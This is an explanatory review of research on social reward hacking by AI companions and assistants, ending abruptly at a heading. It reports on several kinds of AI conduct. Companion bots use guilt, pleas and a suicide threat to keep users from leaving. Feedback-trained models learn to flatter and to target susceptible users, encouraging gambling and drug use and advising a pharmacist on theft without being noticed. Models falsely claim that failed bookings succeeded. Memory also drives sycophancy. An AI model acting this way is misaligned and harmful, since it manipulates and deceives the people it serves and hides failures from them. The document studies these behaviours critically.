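Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, describes how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the systems would negotiate those standards.

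Roles partly explain why Diana's case feels different from Bob's. Someone who hires a trainer expects to be pushed, within bounds both sides understand, even on days when they would rather not be, whereas people don't generally open a news feed to acquire a new view of who runs the world. Roles also set limits that don't depend on predicting anyone's future preferences. For example, a doctor may not date a patient, even if the patient would be happy about it.

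This works best for roles that people already know how to fill. A tutoring program can take most of its standards from human tutors. An assistant that comforts someone every night, remembers everything she has said, drafts her messages and is sold by subscription resembles a friend, a therapist, a secretary and a product. Each of these comes with different rules about when she should be told something she doesn't want to hear.

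## Social reward hacking as a failure mode

Kirk and colleagues define social reward hacking as an AI's use of "social and relational cues" to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that put short-term rewards in its objective ahead of the user's long-term psychological well-being. Their examples of such rewards are longer conversations, positive ratings and the disclosure of information. People usually have some idea what a friend, therapist or salesperson gains by being warm. When an assistant is warm to a user, the likely gain is a thumbs-up or another twenty minutes of conversation.

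The definition contains four conditions:

- The AI uses a social or relational cue, such as praise, affection, a confidence about itself or a plea.
- The cue changes what the user wants or how the user sees things.
- That change increases a short-term reward in the AI's objective.
- The user's long-term well-being suffers.

In social reward hacking, the reward has to rise because the user changed. If a user chats for an hour because her train is delayed, and the assistant happens to praise her during that time, the praise didn't cause the longer conversation. The requirement that the system put reward "over" long-term well-being is less precise. It could cover any system that gives long-term well-being no weight, even if nobody is harmed, but then nearly all friendly chatbots trained only on ratings would qualify. The concept is more informative if it requires actual harm.

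### Four replies

| Reply | Social cue | Change in the user | Gain in reward | Long-term cost | Social reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery: it calls her angry message to the man brave and wise | Yes | She thinks better of the message | Thumbs-up | Possible, if she sends it | Yes, if the praise misleads her to her cost |
| Plea: it begs her not to log off | Yes | She feels guilty or curious | Longer session | Possible, if it costs her sleep most nights | Yes, if it works and the losses build up |
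| Honest warmth: it says the evening sounds hard and helps her plan what to ask | Yes | She feels calmer and readier to ring him | Thumbs-up | None | No |
| Useful answer: it points out a deadline in her lease, and she asks five more questions | No | She knows more | Longer session | None | No |

To tell whether the flattery was good for the user, someone would have to judge whether the message deserved the praise, then compare users who got praise with users who got a frank opinion, both that night and some weeks later. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which flattery and agreement biased adults' strategic decisions. Harm is therefore plausible, but that research can't establish that this compliment caused any.

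Testing whether a plea to stay harms users requires an experiment that randomly gives some users a plea and others a plain goodbye, then follows both groups long enough to detect lost sleep or neglected friends. If a user ignores the plea, it has failed to keep the user in the conversation.

Warmth is hard for auditors to judge because it can look the same as flattery in the logs until its effects show. A false claim of fellow feeling that did the woman nothing but good would not count as social reward hacking, because dishonesty isn't one of the conditions, though one might object to it for other reasons. Julian De Freitas, who studies companion apps at Harvard Business School, says in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used about 47,000 turns of real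 conversation to estimate how three products respond to vulnerable users. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika consistently asked questions and stayed present. Asking a vulnerable user a question might be good support or a way to keep them typing, and we can't tell which from a response profile alone.

One could test the lease answer by removing the friendly phrasing and seeing whether conversations get shorter. If they don't, the content is keeping her in the conversation. An assistant that padded its advice to lengthen the session would be hacking its reward without using any social cues.

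Records of real use rarely show whether a cue caused the gain in reward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. But either the user or the chatbot could have sent that message, and people who are falling in love probably talk for longer anyway.

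### A cleaning robot and a confidence trick

One of the idea's two sources is reward hacking, which in AI safety research means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Kirk and colleagues use an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, in which a cleaning robot knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. Suppose the robot gets a point for each mess it clears, and the household makes three messes a day. A robot that only tidies earns three points a day, while one that also breaks ten vases and cleans them up earns thirteen. The reward counts acts of cleaning, but the owner wants a clean floor. Similarly, a thumbs-up for comfort counts acts of comfort. If the woman stopped worrying about the man, she would have nothing to thank the assistant for, so replies that leave her slightly unsure could earn more over a month than a reply that settled the matter.

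*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, along with needless length and overfitting to benchmarks. One cause it lists is that a system and its evaluator adapt to each other. Unlike a cleaning robot, which can't alter the rule that counts messes, an assistant can change the person who gives it a thumbs-up.

Social engineering, the other source, is a security term for getting at information or assets by winning someone's trust instead of breaking the software. Romance fraud is a common version, and Kirk and colleagues cite British police figures that put recent losses from it at £94.7 million. The comparison with AI is limited, because a fraudster acts knowingly and keeps the money.

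Social reward hacking does not require a deliberate plan. Suppose a companion model answers 2% of goodbyes with a plea to stay because lovers often do so in the text it learned from. If pleas keep people talking and training rewards longer conversations, each new version will plead more often. Training may even confine the pleas to users who respond to them. This can happen even if no one wants it, including the user, and even if the model has no concept of loneliness. Kirk and colleagues open their paper with a blogger who fell in love with an AI character without having expected or wished to, and who described the experience as having his mind hacked. They suspect the problem may be worst when neither side intends it, because people can at least recognise and guard against a deliberate attack.

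### Neighbouring concepts

Sycophancy overlaps with social reward hacking, but each can occur alone. A model that politely accepts a user's wrong date for a battle is sycophantic even if nobody's preferences change and no one is worse off. An AI companion that refuses to let its user leave may be hacking its reward without agreeing with her.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) examine four features of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Social reward hacking requires only the incentive and the harm, so an open plea such as "please don't go" can count. Manipulation is broader in other ways. A model can learn it by imitating manipulative people in its training text, without being rewarded for it. It also needn't be social. A recommender might draw viewers into a long video series that they keep watching because they don't want to waste the hours already spent.

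Dark patterns are interface designs that work against the user, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Kirk and colleagues warn that companies may deliberately build "dark AI" on the same principle, using social cues instead of buttons. If a developer writes pleas for the user to stay into a companion's instructions, they can be deleted, but if training produced the pleas, the reward has to change. The distinction between deliberate and accidental pleas blurs when a company notices that an accidental one lengthens sessions and keeps it, because the company is then selecting the behaviour as training otherwise would.

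Heavy use alone doesn't make a pleasant product a case of social reward hacking. Someone who spends an hour each evening in a romantic role-play, knows what it is and doesn't neglect anything they care about is much like a reader of romance novels. This changes if the AI companion gradually persuades them that nobody else understands them.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

An app has an unusually clear opportunity to use social cues when someone is about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share passed half among some of the longest conversations. De Freitas explains in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a farewell gives the app "a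 voluntary signal" that the user is leaving.

The team then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. The share they judged emotionally manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it gives 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others pressed the user with questions, hinted at something worth staying for, described physically holding the user back or ignored the farewell.

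The replies came from real apps, but the user was simulated, so the rates may differ from those in ordinary use. The team picked popular characters on three of the platforms, so some pleas may come from the character rather than from training. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning produced the behaviour.

To measure the effects of manipulative replies to a goodbye, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, told them to say goodbye, and randomly assigned the companion's reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

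| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Teaser: it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: it demands an answer first | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Too soon: it asks if the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness: it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

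Every manipulative reply kept people longer. The widely quoted claim that these tactics raise engagement "up to 14×" comes from the teaser. That figure is accurate for the number of messages, but the baseline was an average of about a quarter of a message. People stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

People don't seem to have stayed for fun. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser raised curiosity from about 52 to 68 out of 100 after a 15-minute chat but left expected enjoyment unchanged. It worked just as well after a five-minute chat. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative farewell. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. Over 40% were polite about it, and one reassured the companion, "You have been more than enough".

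The experiments show that a social cue given as a user says goodbye can arouse curiosity or anger and lengthen the session. They did not measure long-term well-being. They also do not show that training led any app to use these cues, since the researchers took the manipulative replies from the audited apps and tested only how people reacted to them. The results do give some reason to doubt that a firm will protect its users in order to keep them. Restraint and neediness made people want to quit, so a firm focused on long-term retention would drop them, but the teaser held people longest and did not make them any more inclined to quit.

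### Audits in 2026

Later audits cover more than farewells. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play companions in 1,300 scenarios. On average, unsafe behaviour appeared in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. At seven turns, the rate was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. These figures are not comparable with the 37.4%, because the simulated users were told to provoke the harm and the total includes hate speech and sexual content as well as manipulation. But they do suggest that testing only the first reply would miss most of the unsafe behaviour.

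*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages based on real conversations. Its checks cover nine behaviours, including flattery, offering the AI as a replacement for human company, and "engagement hooks", which extend a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Grok-3 failed 67.3% of the checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8%. The team kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed, so these rates overstate how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. The fall also appears in longer conversations that the team kept private. Models with greater general capability don't always do better, since GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both failed more checks than Grok-4.7.

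Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, describe how such behaviour feels to people in relationships with AI. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most of them also shared parts of their chats. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He ended up asking what was worrying it. The interviews show that such exchanges can happen, but they can't show how often, partly because the researchers recruited some participants from among people who had posted about their AI relationships online.

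### Resisting the off switch

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if people can modify it or shut it down without resistance. They worry that systems will resist shutdown because almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running. On a smaller scale, a companion AI rewarded for conversation has a reason to keep the user talking, since it gets no reward once the user leaves. Kirk and colleagues therefore regard emotional tactics that prevent a user from ending the relationship as a breach of corrigibility, even though these tactics influence the user and don't disable the off switch.

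Replika chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app, according to Kirk and colleagues. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete Replika after an exam, and said its farewell "made me second-guess everything". When another tried to leave a possessive Character.AI companion, it threatened suicide. Knowing that a machine wrote the words may not protect users much. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* describes a Danish man who knew this and still felt that someone he loved was begging him to stay.

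A companion can also become hard to switch off even if it never pleads. De Freitas and his team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates that altered chatbots people were attached to. The Harvard Gazette reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika removed erotic role-play, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, reportedly a colder and less sycophantic model. These users are probably more attached than most. Even so, making a model less flattering may mean upsetting the people its flattery has affected.

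A companion that pleads with a user not to leave is only partly like a system that resists shutdown. The model keeps serving other people after one user logs off, so a system trying to survive would have no need to stop that user from leaving. The plea can also be part of a role. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a mentally ill character from a book, so its threat is weak evidence that it was protecting its reward. Users also keep real control, at least in the experiments, where a prominent button ended the conversation. And when a company closes a companion service against its users' wishes, the users are the ones who resist.

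Not every intervention at the end of a relationship is a form of resistance. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that an ending helped users reach closure when they had chosen it and it was clearly final. Users who blamed the platform for a change and thought it could be reversed tended to get stuck trying to restore the old companion. A good farewell might therefore take a little longer than a blunt one, provided it helps the person leave.

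### If people get what they want

According to Kirk and colleagues, Replika's chief executive once asked how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there for them and never criticises them. On this view, a companion that people love is simply a good product, and it is insulting to customers to describe their attachment as the result of social reward hacking.

The farewell experiments are a partial answer, since people stayed in the conversation without expecting to enjoy it more, and most of those who replied repeated that they were leaving. But the researchers had told them when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to stop. The experiments are also no answer in the case of flattery, which people often enjoy.

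A better reply is that "hacking" refers to the reward. The designers meant a thumbs-up to indicate that a user was better off. If the assistant earns thumbs-ups without making the user better off, it has hacked the reward, however pleased the user is. Similarly, the owner of the cleaning robot might love watching it work even though it breaks vases.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants shows how hard it can be to say what someone wants. His AI companion claimed to be autistic and to have a family that hated this about it, which made him feel understood. He said that it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. He also wanted to leave one of his companion platforms, Kindroid, but couldn't stick to the decision because the characters seemed so alive. Both statements are about what he wants, but a company that tracked only his subscription would miss his wish to leave.

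The objector is right about some users, though. If a person understands how the product works, can leave when they choose and would still approve of it after a month away, critics need to point to some other loss, beyond their own distaste for the relationship, before they call it social reward hacking.

### Testing without a theory of well-being

Researchers can check for a social cue, a change in the user and a gain in reward even though nobody agrees on what long-term well-being is. They need to settle that question only to judge whether the user's long-term well-being suffered, so the disagreement doesn't make the whole concept of social reward hacking untestable.

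Theories of well-being sometimes agree that a tactic harms the user. Consider a participant whose companion "grabbed" him by the arm and who stayed another minute to argue. A hedonist would see irritation with no added enjoyment, a desire theorist would see someone kept from doing what he wanted, and a list theorist would see a small loss of autonomy. All three would count it as a loss, though a tiny one. The verdict depends most on the theory for the teaser, the most effective tactic in the study. The teaser creates a desire to know something and then perhaps satisfies it, which a desire theorist could count as a benefit.

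Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing for behaviour that earlier research links to risk, and they say that a failed check does not demonstrate harm to a user. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it detects only possible cases of social reward hacking. To confirm one, researchers have to establish whether the person would have been better off without the behaviour. Randomised trials can test this by varying the behaviour, for example by increasing or decreasing a model's relationship-seeking, as *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) does. Researchers can then report sleep, loneliness and life satisfaction separately, so that readers with different theories of what is good for the user can draw their own conclusions.

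Lack of access to deployed systems may be a bigger obstacle than the philosophical questions. In their manipulation paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly monitor a deployed recommender without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give when the findings might embarrass them. Companions present the same problem. An outsider can count a companion's pleas, but to learn whether training produced them, someone has to know what the developer rewarded and compare versions of the model trained with and without that reward.

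## How training on user feedback singles out susceptible people

Researchers who can't inspect how a company trained its companion can still train their own model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took models that already had safety training and rewarded them for thumbs-ups from simulated users. The resulting models encouraged users to gamble, drink and steal. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

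Williams and colleagues call feedback gameable if a system can get a positive rating by harmful or deceptive means. The woman's thumbs-up is gameable on nights when she would give it for a reassuring but unsupported guess about the man.

### The training loop

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each round of training had four steps:

- The model replied to users in a batch of conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the openings, about 128,000 in total.
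- A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
- The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and ignored the rest. Out of 160 conversations, this leaves ten of each.
- A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

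The updated model then held the next batch of conversations, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising. KTO learns from single replies labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data better than methods that need a choice between two replies. Real users leave most replies unrated, but the simulated users were very bad at doing this, so the team had them rate replies on a scale and counted only the highest and lowest ratings as thumbs up or down.

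There were four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to indulge a harmful habit, such as gambling | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of an error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
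| Advice on an action | Is unsure about trying something risky, such as online bingo | The user tries it and has a good time | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Asks something that reveals their politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, Llama behaved well apart from some bad advice in the third setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. With KTO, new behaviour can emerge only from random variation in the model's replies, so Williams and colleagues had not assumed that the model would depart from its safety training. It did so within a few rounds, and its replies became more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a scratch-card habit was thinking of selling medicines from work. The trained model praised the plan and suggested how to avoid being noticed.

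The same thing happened with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, although the team tuned the training less carefully for those models. Some of the behaviour carried over to new situations. A model trained only to give advice on risky actions consistently lied about failed bookings.

### Why two per cent is enough

In these first experiments, every user gave gameable feedback. Williams and colleagues thought this was least realistic for therapy conversations, because many people who ask for help with a habit want someone to talk them out of it. They therefore divided the therapy users into gameable users, who gave high ratings to replies that supported the habit, and others, who gave high ratings to replies that discouraged it. Each user had background notes, like those in an assistant's memory, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent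 on the chatbot and the others as independent.

The sensible majority don't outvote a 2% minority, and a small example with invented numbers shows why. Each entry is the chance of a thumbs-up.

| Policy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.790 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.214 |
| Encouraging with gameable users, frank with the rest | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.802 |

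If the model had to treat everyone alike, the majority would protect the minority, because being frank with everyone scores 0.790 and encouraging everyone scores only 0.214. A model that can tell users apart scores higher than universal frankness by the gameable share of users multiplied by 0.6, which is 0.012 here. This advantage shrinks with the minority but never becomes a loss. Training also adjusts the probability of a reply given everything in the input, including the notes about the user. Thumbs-ups from independent users therefore teach the model to be frank with them, but do little to stop it from encouraging gameable users.

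The harm in this example depends on personalisation, so the quality of the clues matters. Let p be the probability, given what the model has read, that a user is gameable. Encouragement then earns 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) and frankness earns 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p), so encouragement earns more when p is above one half. If 2% of users are gameable, the initial odds against a given user being gameable are 49 to 1. A single clue must therefore be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest for encouragement to earn more. Few single remarks are that revealing, but several together can be. Three independent clues, each four times as common among gameable users, are together 64 times as common. The model might find one such clue in an evening's chat and could easily find three in two months of remembered chats.

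Williams and colleagues also tested how obvious the clues had to be, this time with populations that were half gameable:

- When the notes mentioned only a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with notes about gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" made a safety-trained model more careful.
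- When there were no notes but the opening messages differed clearly, it again learned faster than with the notes.
- When the messages differed only subtly, it struggled to tell users apart if it replied once, but had no trouble if it replied twice.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to work out who was who from the conversation. It ended up giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

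The last result shows that targeting can also harm people who are not susceptible, if the model mistakes them for people who are. It also suggests a limit of the 2% experiment, in which the notes described the vulnerable users' character almost explicitly. With weaker clues, a very small minority would be safer, because a model that often misjudged people would lose more reward from the majority than it gained from the minority.

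### What average scores miss

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language to see whether standard tests would catch them. The first sycophancy benchmark measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. The second tests whether a model's feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions is kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it.

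Training often made no difference to these scores, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, so averaging over a population can't explain the result. The tests were probably measuring something else, since a model can tell a gambler to keep going without also changing its answer to a quiz question. The model trained with 2% gameable users showed no differences from the original model on these scores. Quiz questions come with no notes about the person asking, so they lack the clue that triggers the harmful behaviour.

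Even a test with the right clues could miss the problem if developers looked only at the average result. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 90% of gameable users and to nobody else. If 2% of the test conversations involve such users, the overall rate of harm is 1.8%. A developer who had set a limit of 2% would pass the model despite its harmful replies to nearly all gameable users. Williams and colleagues compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes what a model does, although attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose and this behaviour arose from ordinary feedback.

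The team could sometimes see the targeting in the model's written reasoning. They gave a model trained with 10% gameable users a private scratchpad and two versions of a man three days off methamphetamine who was tempted to take some to get through his shifts. When the notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot, the scratchpad contained a plan to approve of his taking the drug, and the reply followed it. The model helped him look for alternatives when the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but they warn that it may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply. They also had to prompt the model very insistently to get more than vague justifications.

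Mixing safety data into the training and filtering out harmful conversations each helped only partly. The safety data improved the models' benchmark scores but left much of the harmful behaviour in place, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### From simulated users to real ones

The researchers wrote the gameable feedback into their simulation. In the overspending version of therapy talk, for example, they told the model rating the replies that a gameable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiments therefore show what training does if some people reward such replies, but not how many real people do.

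Other parts of the set-up made bad behaviour easier to learn. The booking tool always failed, and the assistant was told that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. It was also told not to give ticket details after a failure, so a false confirmation still broke the rules. In the advice setting, people who took the risky action always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues admit that these features are unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and did not try to estimate how often it would.

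The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and date from 2024. Larger models might resist harmful training better, or they might be better at spotting susceptible users, and we can't tell which from these results. The team also tried conversations of up to ten turns to see whether a longer horizon would strengthen the incentive to influence users. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one- or two-turn conversations.

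Williams and colleagues reply that their result depends on only a few real people giving feedback that an assistant can game. Some people like having their views confirmed, and some rate a response before its downsides appear. Almost nobody can see what an assistant does with its tools. A few people may reward harmful responses on purpose.

Some evidence from real people supports part of this. Jiaxin Wen and others found that RLHF could lead models to mislead human evaluators about facts and code. A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. Training on user feedback lets it learn tricks that work on one kind of person. When Han and colleagues trained models on heart reactions from Meta's real users, the models became bubblier, but the published results don't show whether they treated some users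 differently from others.

People's choices between replies reward flattery less than one might expect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automatic grader to score how agreeable the replies were in three sets of human judgements. They took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one.

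| Source of preferences | Who chose | Gap in favour of agreeable replies |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers on an open website | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 points |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Agreement is often appropriate, for instance when the user is right, and many of the gaps came from such cases. But for claims about morals or relationships that the grader judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the closest of the three to someone tapping a thumbs-up, since they judge replies to their own questions. People in general seem to have only a weak taste for flattery, but some people reward it strongly in some conversations, and that is enough for a model to target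 them. The team audited these preferences but did not train a model on them.

A developer could instead use another model as the judge, but that model may reward agreeing with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking schemes for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The scheme for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The team then trained a small Llama model separately on each scheme and on an opposite scheme that played the value down. They measured inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user said. It averaged 39.9% after training on the original schemes and 36.9% after training on the opposites. The team had picked values likely to cause trouble. Training on 20 values picked at random produced differences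 in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

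OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The second, published on 2 May, described several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and others involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Adding a reward can weaken the influence of an existing one even if the existing one stays the same. For example, a candid reply that scores 0.10 higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 0.30 lower on thumbs still wins overall when thumbs have a tenth of the main signal's weight, but loses when they have half.

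OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update on prepared test questions, and the results generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In a live comparison, the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though others were more concerned with tone and style. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it and staff had already discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o.

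The company then launched the update because users had responded well, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The live comparison relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and usage patterns. The ratings were also part of the new training signal, so the comparison could hardly have revealed that they were a bad guide.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user data looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to earlier trials, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first explanation, it had also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback and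 to let users choose among several personalities. That choice would help a user who knows she wants candour, but it would also give the model another clue about who prefers to hear agreement.

The episode shows that a leading company could add user feedback to training, test the result on users and still release a model it had to withdraw. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the problem, because neither explanation includes results for a version trained without them, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The episode also doesn't show that training singled out susceptible users, since the change was broad enough for the company to notice within two days. If only one user in fifty had received the flattery, and had liked it, the same tests would have looked at least as good and fewer people would have complained.

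### Memory and profiles

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as an assistant letting a stored belief or preference shape an answer without judging whether it should. This can happen even when the new question doesn't mention the belief. An assistant can reasonably use a note that someone is vegetarian to choose a recipe, but it shouldn't use a note that a woman thinks the man she's dating is shy to explain away a month of cancelled dates. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests for a failure that only assistants with memory can have, in which the model confirms a memory it doesn't have.

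*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used real conversations from 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, either with a student's chats, with a memory profile distilled from those chats, or with no context. They had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person might be at fault.

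| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with memory profile | Change with full chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much bigger effect than the tens of thousands of words it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Two other results support this. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. In the two models the team checked, a more accurate picture of the student's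 personality made no significant difference to how much the model sided with the student.

The models' explanations of political topics moved closer to a student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model had worked out those views very accurately. Having the student's chats did not by itself produce this shift. An assistant may therefore side with every user in personal disputes and still tailor its political explanations to each user's views.

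Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented personas. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular persona, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that persona directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different persona's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science and coding lowered agreement by 1.5 points, while a long conversation involving a persona raised it by about 2 points, even if the message was designed for a different persona. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

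The two experiments had conflicting results on whether the information has to fit the person. One reason may be that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message for one persona, so anyone else's profile would seem out of place beside it. The conflicts in *Interaction Context* could have happened to any student.

Results from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* suggest that memory more often makes a model agreeable to nearly everyone than to particular individuals. When personalisation produced sycophancy on a question, it did so with at least three quarters of the user profiles in 57.8% of cases, and with a quarter of them or fewer in only 5.5%. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model targeted particular users after training had rewarded it for telling users apart.

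Tests designed to find failures produce much higher failure rates. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on 200 cases of memory-induced sycophancy. The questions were neutral, so the pressure came from the stored beliefs. But the team had used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made other models fail, then kept those that also made further models fail. The figure shows that nearly every model has this weakness, though ordinary users would meet it less often. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant memories. The two abilities were only weakly related, so a model that avoids flattering the user doesn't necessarily ignore what it knows about them.

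The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a pattern that resembles targeting in models people already use. When given no user profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. In the human preference data, people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement also favoured agreeable replies more strongly. Training on these preferences could have taught the models to agree more with such users. The models could also have learned this earlier from ordinary human conversations, in which people also tend to give way to someone who won't be contradicted.

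## What has been measured in people

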